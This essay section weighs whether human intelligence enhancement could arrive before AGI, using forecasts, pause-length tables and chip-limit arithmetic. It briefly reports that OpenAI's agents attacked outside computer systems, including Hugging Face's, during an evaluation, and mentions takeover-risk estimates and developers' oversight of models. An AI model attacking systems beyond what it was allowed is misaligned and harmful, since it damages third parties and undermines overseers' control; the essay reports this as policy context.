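If one of these methods produced a large group of unusually able adults before AGI arrived, their effect on its date would depend on the work they chose and on how everyone else reacted. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would lower the risk of AGI killing everyone, and he set out the case against that view in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Both essays rely on argument, with almost no data.

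His shortest argument is the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. If making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, then making them more intelligent probably would, unless today's level happens to be the best. But less capable researchers would take longer to build AGI, so someone who considers AGI the main danger could reasonably say that lower intelligence would reduce the risk. Applied only to the date of AGI, the test suggests that more capable people would bring it forward unless they refused to build it or stopped others from building it.

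### Less reason to build AGI

AI companies justify AGI mainly by what it could do for people. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could cure most diseases. Even some opponents of the current AI race see the appeal. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that almost all the greatest improvements in human welfare came from applying intelligence to problems, so he would like people to build a superintelligence one day if they could steer it.

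Benson-Tilsen thinks human geniuses could provide the same benefits as AGI. If millions of them were already curing cancer and slowing aging, nobody would need to risk building AGI for those things. Anyone who wanted to build it for other reasons would have a harder time justifying it publicly.

He expects the effect to be small. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* he writes that many developers probably want money, power or status and would find another justification for building AI. A hospital that can buy a diagnosis from software for a dollar also won't pay a genius's salary for one. A government that fears a rival's AI will still fear it even if its own scientists are curing cancer.

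The argument is stronger if a ban on AGI is already in force. Patients and their families would be a powerful lobby for lifting it, and steady medical progress without AGI would weaken their case. Before a ban, enhancement might speed up AI instead. Benson-Tilsen's second essay suggests that AI companies might hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace them or shut them down, and that governments might hurry if a rival country had an enhancement program.

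### Agreements and public opinion

An agreement not to build AGI requires rivals to cooperate even though each would gain by cheating. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) studied a simple version of this problem, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players do well if both cooperate, but each can make more in a single round by betraying the other. They grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but over time the higher-scoring groups approached full cooperation while the lower-scoring ones cooperated less and less.

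This is good evidence that ability helps people see the long-term value of keeping an agreement. But the players learned after every round whether their partner had cheated, and they could retaliate in the next one. A company might hide a training run, and if the run produced AGI, other companies might have no chance to retaliate.

Recognizing the danger does not always stop people either. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies kept developing AI. Benson-Tilsen expects that much more capable researchers would find the danger harder to ignore, because it would feel concrete to them, as an infected needle does to anyone who understands how HIV spreads. The history of the atomic bomb suggests otherwise. Los Alamos employed many of the world's best physicists,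 who understood what they were making. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not building a bomb, Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

A more capable public might not agree on AI policy. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) asked about 1,500 American adults how serious a risk climate change was. Those who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided along cultural lines, apparently because they were better at defending their own group's view. Opinion on AI could split in the same way.

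*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives another reason for doubt. Regulation depends less on new ideas than on people explaining the danger, legislators finding time for it and countries negotiating. Enhancement would not speed up any of these much, and most of today's politicians and voters would never receive it. If researchers became faster while regulators did not, the researchers could eventually evade the rules, much as tax evaders get ahead of tax inspectors.

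Enhancement could also cause conflict. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* imagines Bulgaria adopting genetic enhancement and Romania banning it, after which Bulgarians come to treat Romanians as inferior. Two such countries would be unlikely to trust each other to keep an AI treaty. Benson-Tilsen answers that the technology should be cheap and open to everyone. Wide access would strengthen the majority who oppose building AGI more than the small minority who want to build it, but only if the majority used its new ability to oppose AGI.

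### Solving alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to make people smarter mainly so they can solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its builders intend. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, argues that today's researchers are far from a solution and, worse, can't reliably tell whether they have found one, like alchemists who believed they knew how to make gold. Alchemists could fail and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

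They hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own rationalizations and be right whenever they were confident. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, decades before satellite clocks confirmed it, so at least some people can find a correct theory without much trial and error.

Research on ordinary people gives this hope mixed support. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) found that people with higher reasoning scores made more accurate forecasts of world events. But Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that students with higher cognitive ability were no better at recognizing their own biases, and if anything slightly worse. No one with ability well beyond Einstein's exists to be tested.

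Enhancement might help AI developers more than it helps alignment researchers. Developers can try thousands of ideas on working systems, divide the work among many teams and combine whatever succeeds. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that alignment researchers have much less to work with, because the machines that worry them most don't exist yet. Their work is also harder to divide, because they have to understand why earlier approaches failed before they can usefully try a new one.

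The kind of enhancement matters because AI development can use a large number of fairly able people, while alignment may depend on a few exceptional ones. Raising everyone's IQ by five points could therefore speed up AGI more than it speeds up alignment. A method that produced a few hundred people of unprecedented ability might do the reverse, if enough of them chose to work on alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against the AI companies. Neither writer presents human enhancement as a way to delay AGI. Benson-Tilsen adds that if nobody uses a pause to make progress on a lasting solution, the danger will be the same when it ends.

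### Joining the AI companies

Most new AI specialists already go to industry. According to Stanford University's AI Index, 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took industry jobs in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Only about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. That count excludes unpublished company work, and both sets of figures are several years old, but the financial incentive to join industry has grown since then. In 2025 Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, according to *The New York Times*.

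A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Another pointed out that this assumes a worldwide average of 100, although test makers set that average in rich countries. With an average of 90, the number falls to about one million. Either way, high intelligence doesn't lead most people to work on AI risk or to build AI. It is more useful to compare the two groups within the field, where builders far outnumber safety researchers.

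Benson-Tilsen speculates that some gifted children grow up isolated or bullied and are drawn to ambitious technical projects they can pursue alone, such as building AI. If they had more peers of similar ability, they might prefer doing science together to building a machine to do it. He has no data on how common this is.

How much the extra talent would speed up research is easier to estimate. Bostrom once calculated, as Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018) relates, that a 1% improvement in the thinking of the world's 10 million scientists would do as much for progress as 100,000 additional scientists. That sounds like a lot, but research gets harder as a field advances. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a simple equation:

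growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s without raising the economy's growth rate, so each researcher was contributing far less to growth. By its estimate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a 1% larger research workforce would make up for only about ten weeks of decline. By the time of the study, doubling the density of transistors on computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

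Headcounts may understate how much exceptional people contribute. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, whose study of Mathematical Olympiad contestants is discussed in the education section, also found that gold medalists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the top prize for younger mathematicians, as people with PhDs from the ten best mathematics programs. This suggests that a few thousand people at the very top could matter more than a small gain for every scientist, though it doesn't prove that raising someone's ability would have the same effect.

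More capable researchers would also achieve little if AI companies lacked the chips to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power. The two were good substitutes in one version of their model, but researchers could hardly replace computing power in another version, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest models. The data are too sparse to show which version is right.

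Enhanced researchers could speed up AI even when computing power is scarce, because better researchers choose better experiments. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a year, and 10 of them lead to an improvement. Hiring more people of the same ability would change little. But if enhanced researchers chose experiments that succeeded twice as often, the company would get 20 improvements from the same chips. Their contribution would shrink once AI could choose experiments as well as they could.

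Limits on computing power would make the ideas of more capable researchers even more valuable. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven methods in huge data centers, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. Governments can detect data centers by their chips and electricity use, but they can't easily detect Blue research, which enhancement would probably speed up most. A treaty that limited chips might therefore delay AGI for less time if there were many more brilliant researchers, since one of them might find a way to build it with the chips the treaty allowed.

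### Sooner, but in better hands

Bostrom accepted in 2014 that enhancement would bring AGI sooner. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science but could not keep up with machines. He still thought it better, on balance, for more competent people to oversee the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier. In *Superintelligence* he gave a reason to expect enhancement to favor safety. People can improve AI by trial and error, but controlling a superintelligence may have to work the first time, which would depend more on foresight.

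A simple calculation shows what his argument requires. Suppose that at today's pace AGI needs 30 more years of research and alignment needs 40. If enhanced people double the speed of both, AGI takes 15 years and alignment 20. AGI still comes first, but the delay needed for alignment to catch up shrinks from ten years to five, which is a real benefit. For alignment to finish first without any delay to AGI, enhancement would have to speed up alignment over a third more than it speeds up AGI. Benson-Tilsen's points about how hard it is to divide up and test alignment work suggest that enhancement could easily speed up AGI more instead.

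The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu disagree with the general idea that faster progress is safe if people are more intelligent. According to Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, they argue that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so help malicious people make new weapons of mass destruction. A higher average level of competence gives little protection if one person can do great damage. Savulescu also thinks parents should select the child with the best prospects, so he evidently sees a conflict between what is good for a child and what is safe for everyone.

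Bostrom's later work also makes it harder to justify waiting for enhancement. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes a model that weighs the risk of superintelligence against the lives it might save by greatly extending the human lifespan. In the model, the best delay before launching superintelligence is usually a few months or years, and a longer delay is better only when safety research advances at a moderate pace. Enhanced children could not grow up in a few years, so on this model they would help only if AGI were already decades away for other reasons.

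### Whether enhanced people would be aligned

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) that creating millions of people far cleverer than anyone alive would pose its own alignment problem. If science and the economy came to depend on them, everyone else would have to trust their decisions. He considers ordinary people a bad starting point because they seek power and status, some scheme, and great wealth or authority often corrupts them.

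Millidge thinks developers have far more control over an AI than parents or governments have over a person. They can choose its training data, read much of its reasoning, restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, and test many copies from the same starting point. None of this is possible with a person, and an experiment on how genes shape character would take about 20 years. A company that aligns one AI can copy it, whereas every enhanced child would be different. Few people object to deleting a bad AI, but a society could not do the equivalent to a person, so Millidge asks what it would do if a tenth of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths.

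Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, while an AI that sounds human may have motives very unlike a human's. They accept that a small group in charge of superintelligence might try to seize power. They would reduce that danger by starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in well-designed institutions.

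*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, an essay replying to Millidge, adds that change would come slowly enough for laws and schools to adapt. Enhanced people would grow up in many families and countries, so no single company would control them. They would also need the same air, food and climate as everyone else. A commenter on the essay argues that if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, the other 99% could deal with them, whereas one careless AI project could ruin the outcome for everyone.

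Millidge's objection is weak against a gain of 15 or 30 IQ points. At least a million people already have IQs above 145, and they don't seem unusually dangerous. Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) found that among about 700,000 Swedish men, those with higher test scores were less likely to have a conviction for violent crime, although convictions are weak evidence of who would abuse political power. The objection is much stronger against the IQs of 300 he has in mind, since nobody knows how such a person would think.

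Millidge's case for AI also assumes that developers use their tools well. Developers can read a model's reasoning and restore an earlier version, but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

### Person against machine

If AGI arrives anyway, enhanced people would have to compete with it.

| | Person of exceptional ability | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce another | About 25 years | Minutes, if chips are available |
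| Working hours a year | About 2,000 | Up to 8,760 |
| Speed on tasks both can do | One person's pace | Usually several times faster |
| Passing on skills | Years of teaching | An exact copy has them at once |
| Next improvement | A new treatment or a new generation | A new model within months |

Creating enhanced people might not be very expensive. Millidge guesses it would cost roughly $100,000 per person, about the price of one advanced AI server, though the technology doesn't exist yet. At that price, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million births. Spread over a 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year, the initial cost is $1.25 per hour worked.

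An enhanced scientist would cost far more per hour than an AI. The scientist might earn $200 an hour, while an AI that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at $25 per million tokens, costs $9 an hour. Difficult research can require many copies of the AI and costly experiments, so the gap may be smaller in practice, and for some tasks the person could be cheaper for a while.

The gap in the rate of improvement is even larger. At METR's most recent estimate of the pace, the length of task that AI can complete would more than quadruple during a single pregnancy. That pace may not last. Bostrom's formula, as *Superintelligence 6* gives it, helps to explain the difference:

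rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving further

Making people more intelligent gets harder as researchers use up the helpful genetic variants already in the population and reach the limits of brain size. Each new generation of enhanced scientists also has to grow up before it can contribute to the research, whereas AI that does research can contribute within months.

Enhanced people could therefore keep pace with AI only if it stopped improving, either because it reached some technical limit or because governments held it back. Yudkowsky and Soares set a lower bar, in which enhanced people would need only be able enough to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, in a world where nobody was allowed to build an unsafe one first.

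## Lead times set against the forecasts, with and without a slowdown

Enhanced people can influence AGI only if they are working before it arrives. The table collects dates and gains from the sections on each method. It assumes that work on each method starts now and goes well, and that children begin to have an effect at age 25.

| Method | Earliest use | First effect on research or policy | Size of gain | Evidence |
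|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants and modafinil | Now | Same day | 0.1–0.2 SD on simple tests | Dozens of small trials |
| Brain training | Now | Weeks | Almost none beyond the exercises | Many trials, mostly negative |
| Brain stimulation | Now | Weeks | None that is reliable | Small, conflicting trials |
| Implants in healthy people | 2030, on Neuralink's plan | About 2031 | None shown | Patients only |
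| A strong adult treatment, not yet found | 2031–2046 | Perhaps a year or two later | Unknown | None |
| Redesigned university courses | 2027 | 2034 | 0.26 SD on exams | One large trial |
| An extra year of school at 15 | 2029 | 2039 | 1.4–2 IQ points | Strong |
| Embryo selection | Now | 2052 | 3 points in a typical IVF cycle, 7 at best | Models and sibling comparisons |
| Lab-made eggs, then embryo selection | 2035 or later | 2061 or later | 12–15 points | Immature human egg cells |
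| Editing tens or hundreds of variants | About 2055 | About 2081 | 30–60 points in theory | Calculation, plus a few edits in embryos |
| Whole brain emulation | A few decades away | At once | Copies of a person | Partial fly simulations |

Before 2052, no known method gives healthy people more than about two IQ points of lasting general ability, and the stronger methods come later. Only an adult treatment that nobody has found yet could change that. The dates for such a treatment assume ten rounds of experiments, each lasting six months or two years.

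### The chance that AGI has not come first

If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving every year, the chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Children born in 2030 turn 25 in 2055, which is 29 years away. At 5% a year, the chance that they reach that age before AGI arrives is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. At 10% a year, it is about 5%. If they were ready at 20, the chances would be 29% and 8%.

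A median forecast can be turned into a yearly rate. If the median is *m* years away:

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/m)

The AI Impacts respondents' date for HLMI is 2042, which is 16 years away and implies a 4.2% chance of arrival each year. The LEAP experts' date for AGI, adjusted for the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century, is about 2057, which implies a 2.2% chance each year.

| First effect | Example | 5% a year | 10% a year | HLMI survey | LEAP experts |
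|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | University courses | 66% | 43% | 71% | 84% |
| 2039 | Extra school year | 51% | 25% | 57% | 75% |
| 2052 | Embryos chosen now | 26% | 6% | 32% | 56% |
| 2055 | Children born in 2030 | 23% | 5% | 28% | 52% |
| 2061 | Lab-made eggs | 17% | 2.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 2081 | Editing many variants | 6% | 0.3% | 9% | 29% |

Each percentage is the chance that the milestone has not yet arrived. Under the LEAP experts' forecasts, a child born in 2030 has about an even chance of starting work before AGI exists.

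The AI Futures dates leave far less time for these methods. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, before any method in the table that takes more than a year would be ready. If that forecast is treated as a constant 50% chance each year, the chance that no SAR exists by 2055 is one in 500 million. None of the forecasters is that certain. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, would not arrive until after October 2070.

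A constant rate gives the wrong answer here because most of the uncertainty is about the rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be close, with a rate of 50% a year, or far off, with a rate of 2%. The average rate this year is 26%, and holding it constant would put the chance of no AGI by 2055 at about one in 6,000. But in the far-off case that chance is 56%, so the forecaster's overall figure is half of that, or 28%. Someone who thinks AGI may well arrive next year can therefore still have reason to care about people born in 2030.

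The rate can also change over time. It should rise if AI keeps speeding up its own development, and fall if the recent gains turn out to be a one-off. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much progress was accelerating. The LEAP experts' figures are fairly close to a constant rate. They give a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, compared with 25% and 58% from the formula.

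Forecasters who have seen the same recent evidence still disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks AI that is better than any human expert will probably arrive before 2029, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives this a chance of about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which leaves a 24% chance that it has not happened by 2055 if the yearly probability is constant.

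### What ten years sooner is worth

Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. If the annual chance of AGI is 5%, the chance that it arrives within that time is 54%, and if the annual chance is 10%, it is 79%. He considers anyone who puts the 15-year chance above 80% overconfident, so 10% a year is about the highest rate he would find reasonable.

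Benson-Tilsen defends the work by calculating how much it could help in the remaining cases. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe from AGI in year 50, and extra effort now would bring that forward to year 40. The effort matters only if AGI would have arrived between those years. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, it is about 1 point. He considers even one point very valuable, because he expects AGI to kill everyone if nobody has made it safe.

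He adds that bringing the solution forward by a year helps as much as extending a pause by a year, because either one removes a year in which AGI could arrive first. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year and the solution is due in year 40, each raises the chance that the solution comes first by about 0.7 percentage points.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that enhanced people would find a solution that works. If they had only a one in five chance of doing so, the gain would fall from 5 points to 1. It also assumes that the extra effort can save ten years, which is a lot to expect when the children need 25 of the 40 years to grow up.

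Critics object that the benefit depends on AGI taking more than 40 years, and that working directly on AI safety would help sooner. Their objection is supported by a comparison in which the solution still arrives in year 50 but the yearly chance of AGI falls from 5% to 4%. This also gains about 5 percentage points, and part of the protection would begin immediately. Regulation might achieve this, although nobody knows whether it would cost more or less than speeding up the biology by ten years.

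Another suggestion is to make AI safe first, then use it to develop human enhancement quickly. Benson-Tilsen replies that alignment is too hard for this order to work, and compares it to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the moon in 15 years. He also argues that human enhancement is so neglected that a new person can contribute more as perhaps the third person trying to speed it up than as the 3,000th working on AI safety. This neglect is a good reason for a few people to try it, but it doesn't shorten the time the children would need to grow up.

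### Whether AI will shorten the wait

AI could bring the dates forward by speeding up biology. Amodei (2026) predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, biologists might also learn to make safe eggs from blood cells, or find the adult treatment that is still missing.

So far AI has shortened some stages of research much more than others. Insilico Medicine used AI to go from a new biological target for lung scarring to a candidate drug, rentosertib, in about 18 months. It chose the candidate in early 2021, but results from a trial in 71 patients did not appear until June 2025, and larger trials had yet to follow. Better software could not predict how patients would respond, so the company had to treat them and wait for the results.

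When AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to testing. A laboratory with twice as many ideas for making eggs from blood cells still has to grow the cells and check them. If it can't run more experiments than before, the extra ideas mostly go untested.

If AI saves a biologist eight hours in a 40-hour week, the same work goes 1.25 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. If the assumption about biologists is roughly right, AI is shortening the time to AGI faster than it is shortening the time to human enhancement.

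AI could speed up the laboratory work for genetic methods, but it cannot shorten the time children take to grow up. Lab-made eggs need at least nine more years of development. If AI reduced that to one year, the first children would turn 25 in 2053 instead of 2061. Faster research would save the most time for editing many variants, which needs nearly 30 years of laboratory work. Doing that work in three years would move the date from 2081 to about 2055. But an AI that could do ten years of biology in one might already be close to AGI.

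Adult treatments could benefit more, since there is no wait for children to grow up. Suppose each two-year round of experiments takes six months to design a treatment and 18 months to watch its effects. Instant design would cut ten rounds from 20 years to 15. Saving more time would require AI that could predict a treatment's effects well enough to skip some rounds, and the data to train such a system don't exist.

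### The calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, during an evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

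The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported a slower pace, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators. Days earlier, OpenAI had backed mandatory national safety requirements, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The strongest criticism came from David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it. He suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back competitors.

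Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Since then, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, has recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators, and the US and China have moved toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

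Companies have rarely slowed down on their own, because a company that waits risks losing customers, investors and researchers to those that don't. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that safety testers then told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

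In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this leaves open whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country.

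Paul Christiano goes further than Amodei. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, if a company stopped because its AI had become dangerous, China could steal the system and continue the work.

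In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. The pause he proposes would end when security, governance and risk management were good enough, not on a fixed date. Companies might manage that in a few years, long before any child born today grew up. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

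The longest detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up, and accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each deters the other by threatening its computing power. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale, because world leaders would have to set aside politics and self-interest.

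In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement, so the delay is ten years. The AI Futures Project presents the delay as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group's newer forecasts make the plan harder to carry out. If a SAR arrives in 2027, postponing superintelligence until 2040 could require a delay of more than ten years, and governments would have to act almost immediately. Rodriguez and Cox discuss a version in which an American president makes the decision in 2028 or 2029, which might be too late.

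### How long a pause would have to last

To give a method time to matter, a pause has to cover the years between AGI's expected arrival and the method's first effect:

length of pause = date of first effect − date AGI would otherwise arrive

| Method | First effect | SAR in 2027 | HLMI in 2042 | AGI in 2057 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University courses | 2034 | 7 years | None | None |
| Extra school year | 2039 | 12 | None | None |
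| Adult treatment, after 20 years' work | 2046 | 19 | 4 | None |
| Embryo selection | 2052 | 25 | 10 | None |
| Lab-made eggs | 2061 | 34 | 19 | 4 |
| Editing many variants | 2081 | 54 | 39 | 24 |

These are minimum lengths, because a 25-year-old still needs years to produce important work. They also assume that work on the enhancement method continues during the pause.

A delay until 2040 would give the two educational methods enough time, but they have little effect, and a child born in 2027 would be only 13 by then. A delay until 2052 would not help much either if embryo selection stayed as rare as it is today. Genetic enhancement becomes a serious reason for a pause only if the pause lasts until the 2060s or later, or if far more parents use it.

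Slowing down is even less effective than pausing if AGI is near. If AGI needs one more year of work at today's pace, halving the pace delays it by one year. Delaying AGI until embryos selected now turn 25 would require cutting the pace to one twenty-sixth. If AGI needs 16 more years of work, cutting the pace by about 40% would be enough.

A pause of decades would also have to survive many changes of government. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 28% chance of lasting 25 years and a 6% chance of lasting 54. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since then. One such failure might be enough to end a pause on AGI.

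Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that if the world stopped developing AI, it would probably not stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe. Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, intends this to reassure people who fear that a pause would become permanent. The same argument counts against hoping that a pause will last until gene-edited children grow up.

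### Limiting chips instead

Governments could limit computing power much sooner than they could produce enhanced adults. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo supports measures such as tracking chips, enforcing export controls and requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

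If a company now spends 60% of its computing power on research, the 20% limit would cut its experiments by two-thirds as soon as it took effect. The company could undo this by tripling its number of chips, so the rule would also need to limit the total. No form of enhancement could cut experiments that much, at any date. A chip limit also restrains developers whom nobody has persuaded to slow down.

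Chip limits weaken over time because better algorithms need fewer chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a limit set at a tenth of what AGI would need today would hold for only about 27 months. It would probably last longer, because developers need chips to test new algorithms. Christiano's proposal to pause work on algorithms addresses this problem directly, but such work is harder to detect than a data center.

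Enhanced people could help enforce a chip limit, but they could also make it fail sooner. If enhanced researchers found better algorithms twice as fast, the limit would hold for 13 months instead of 27.
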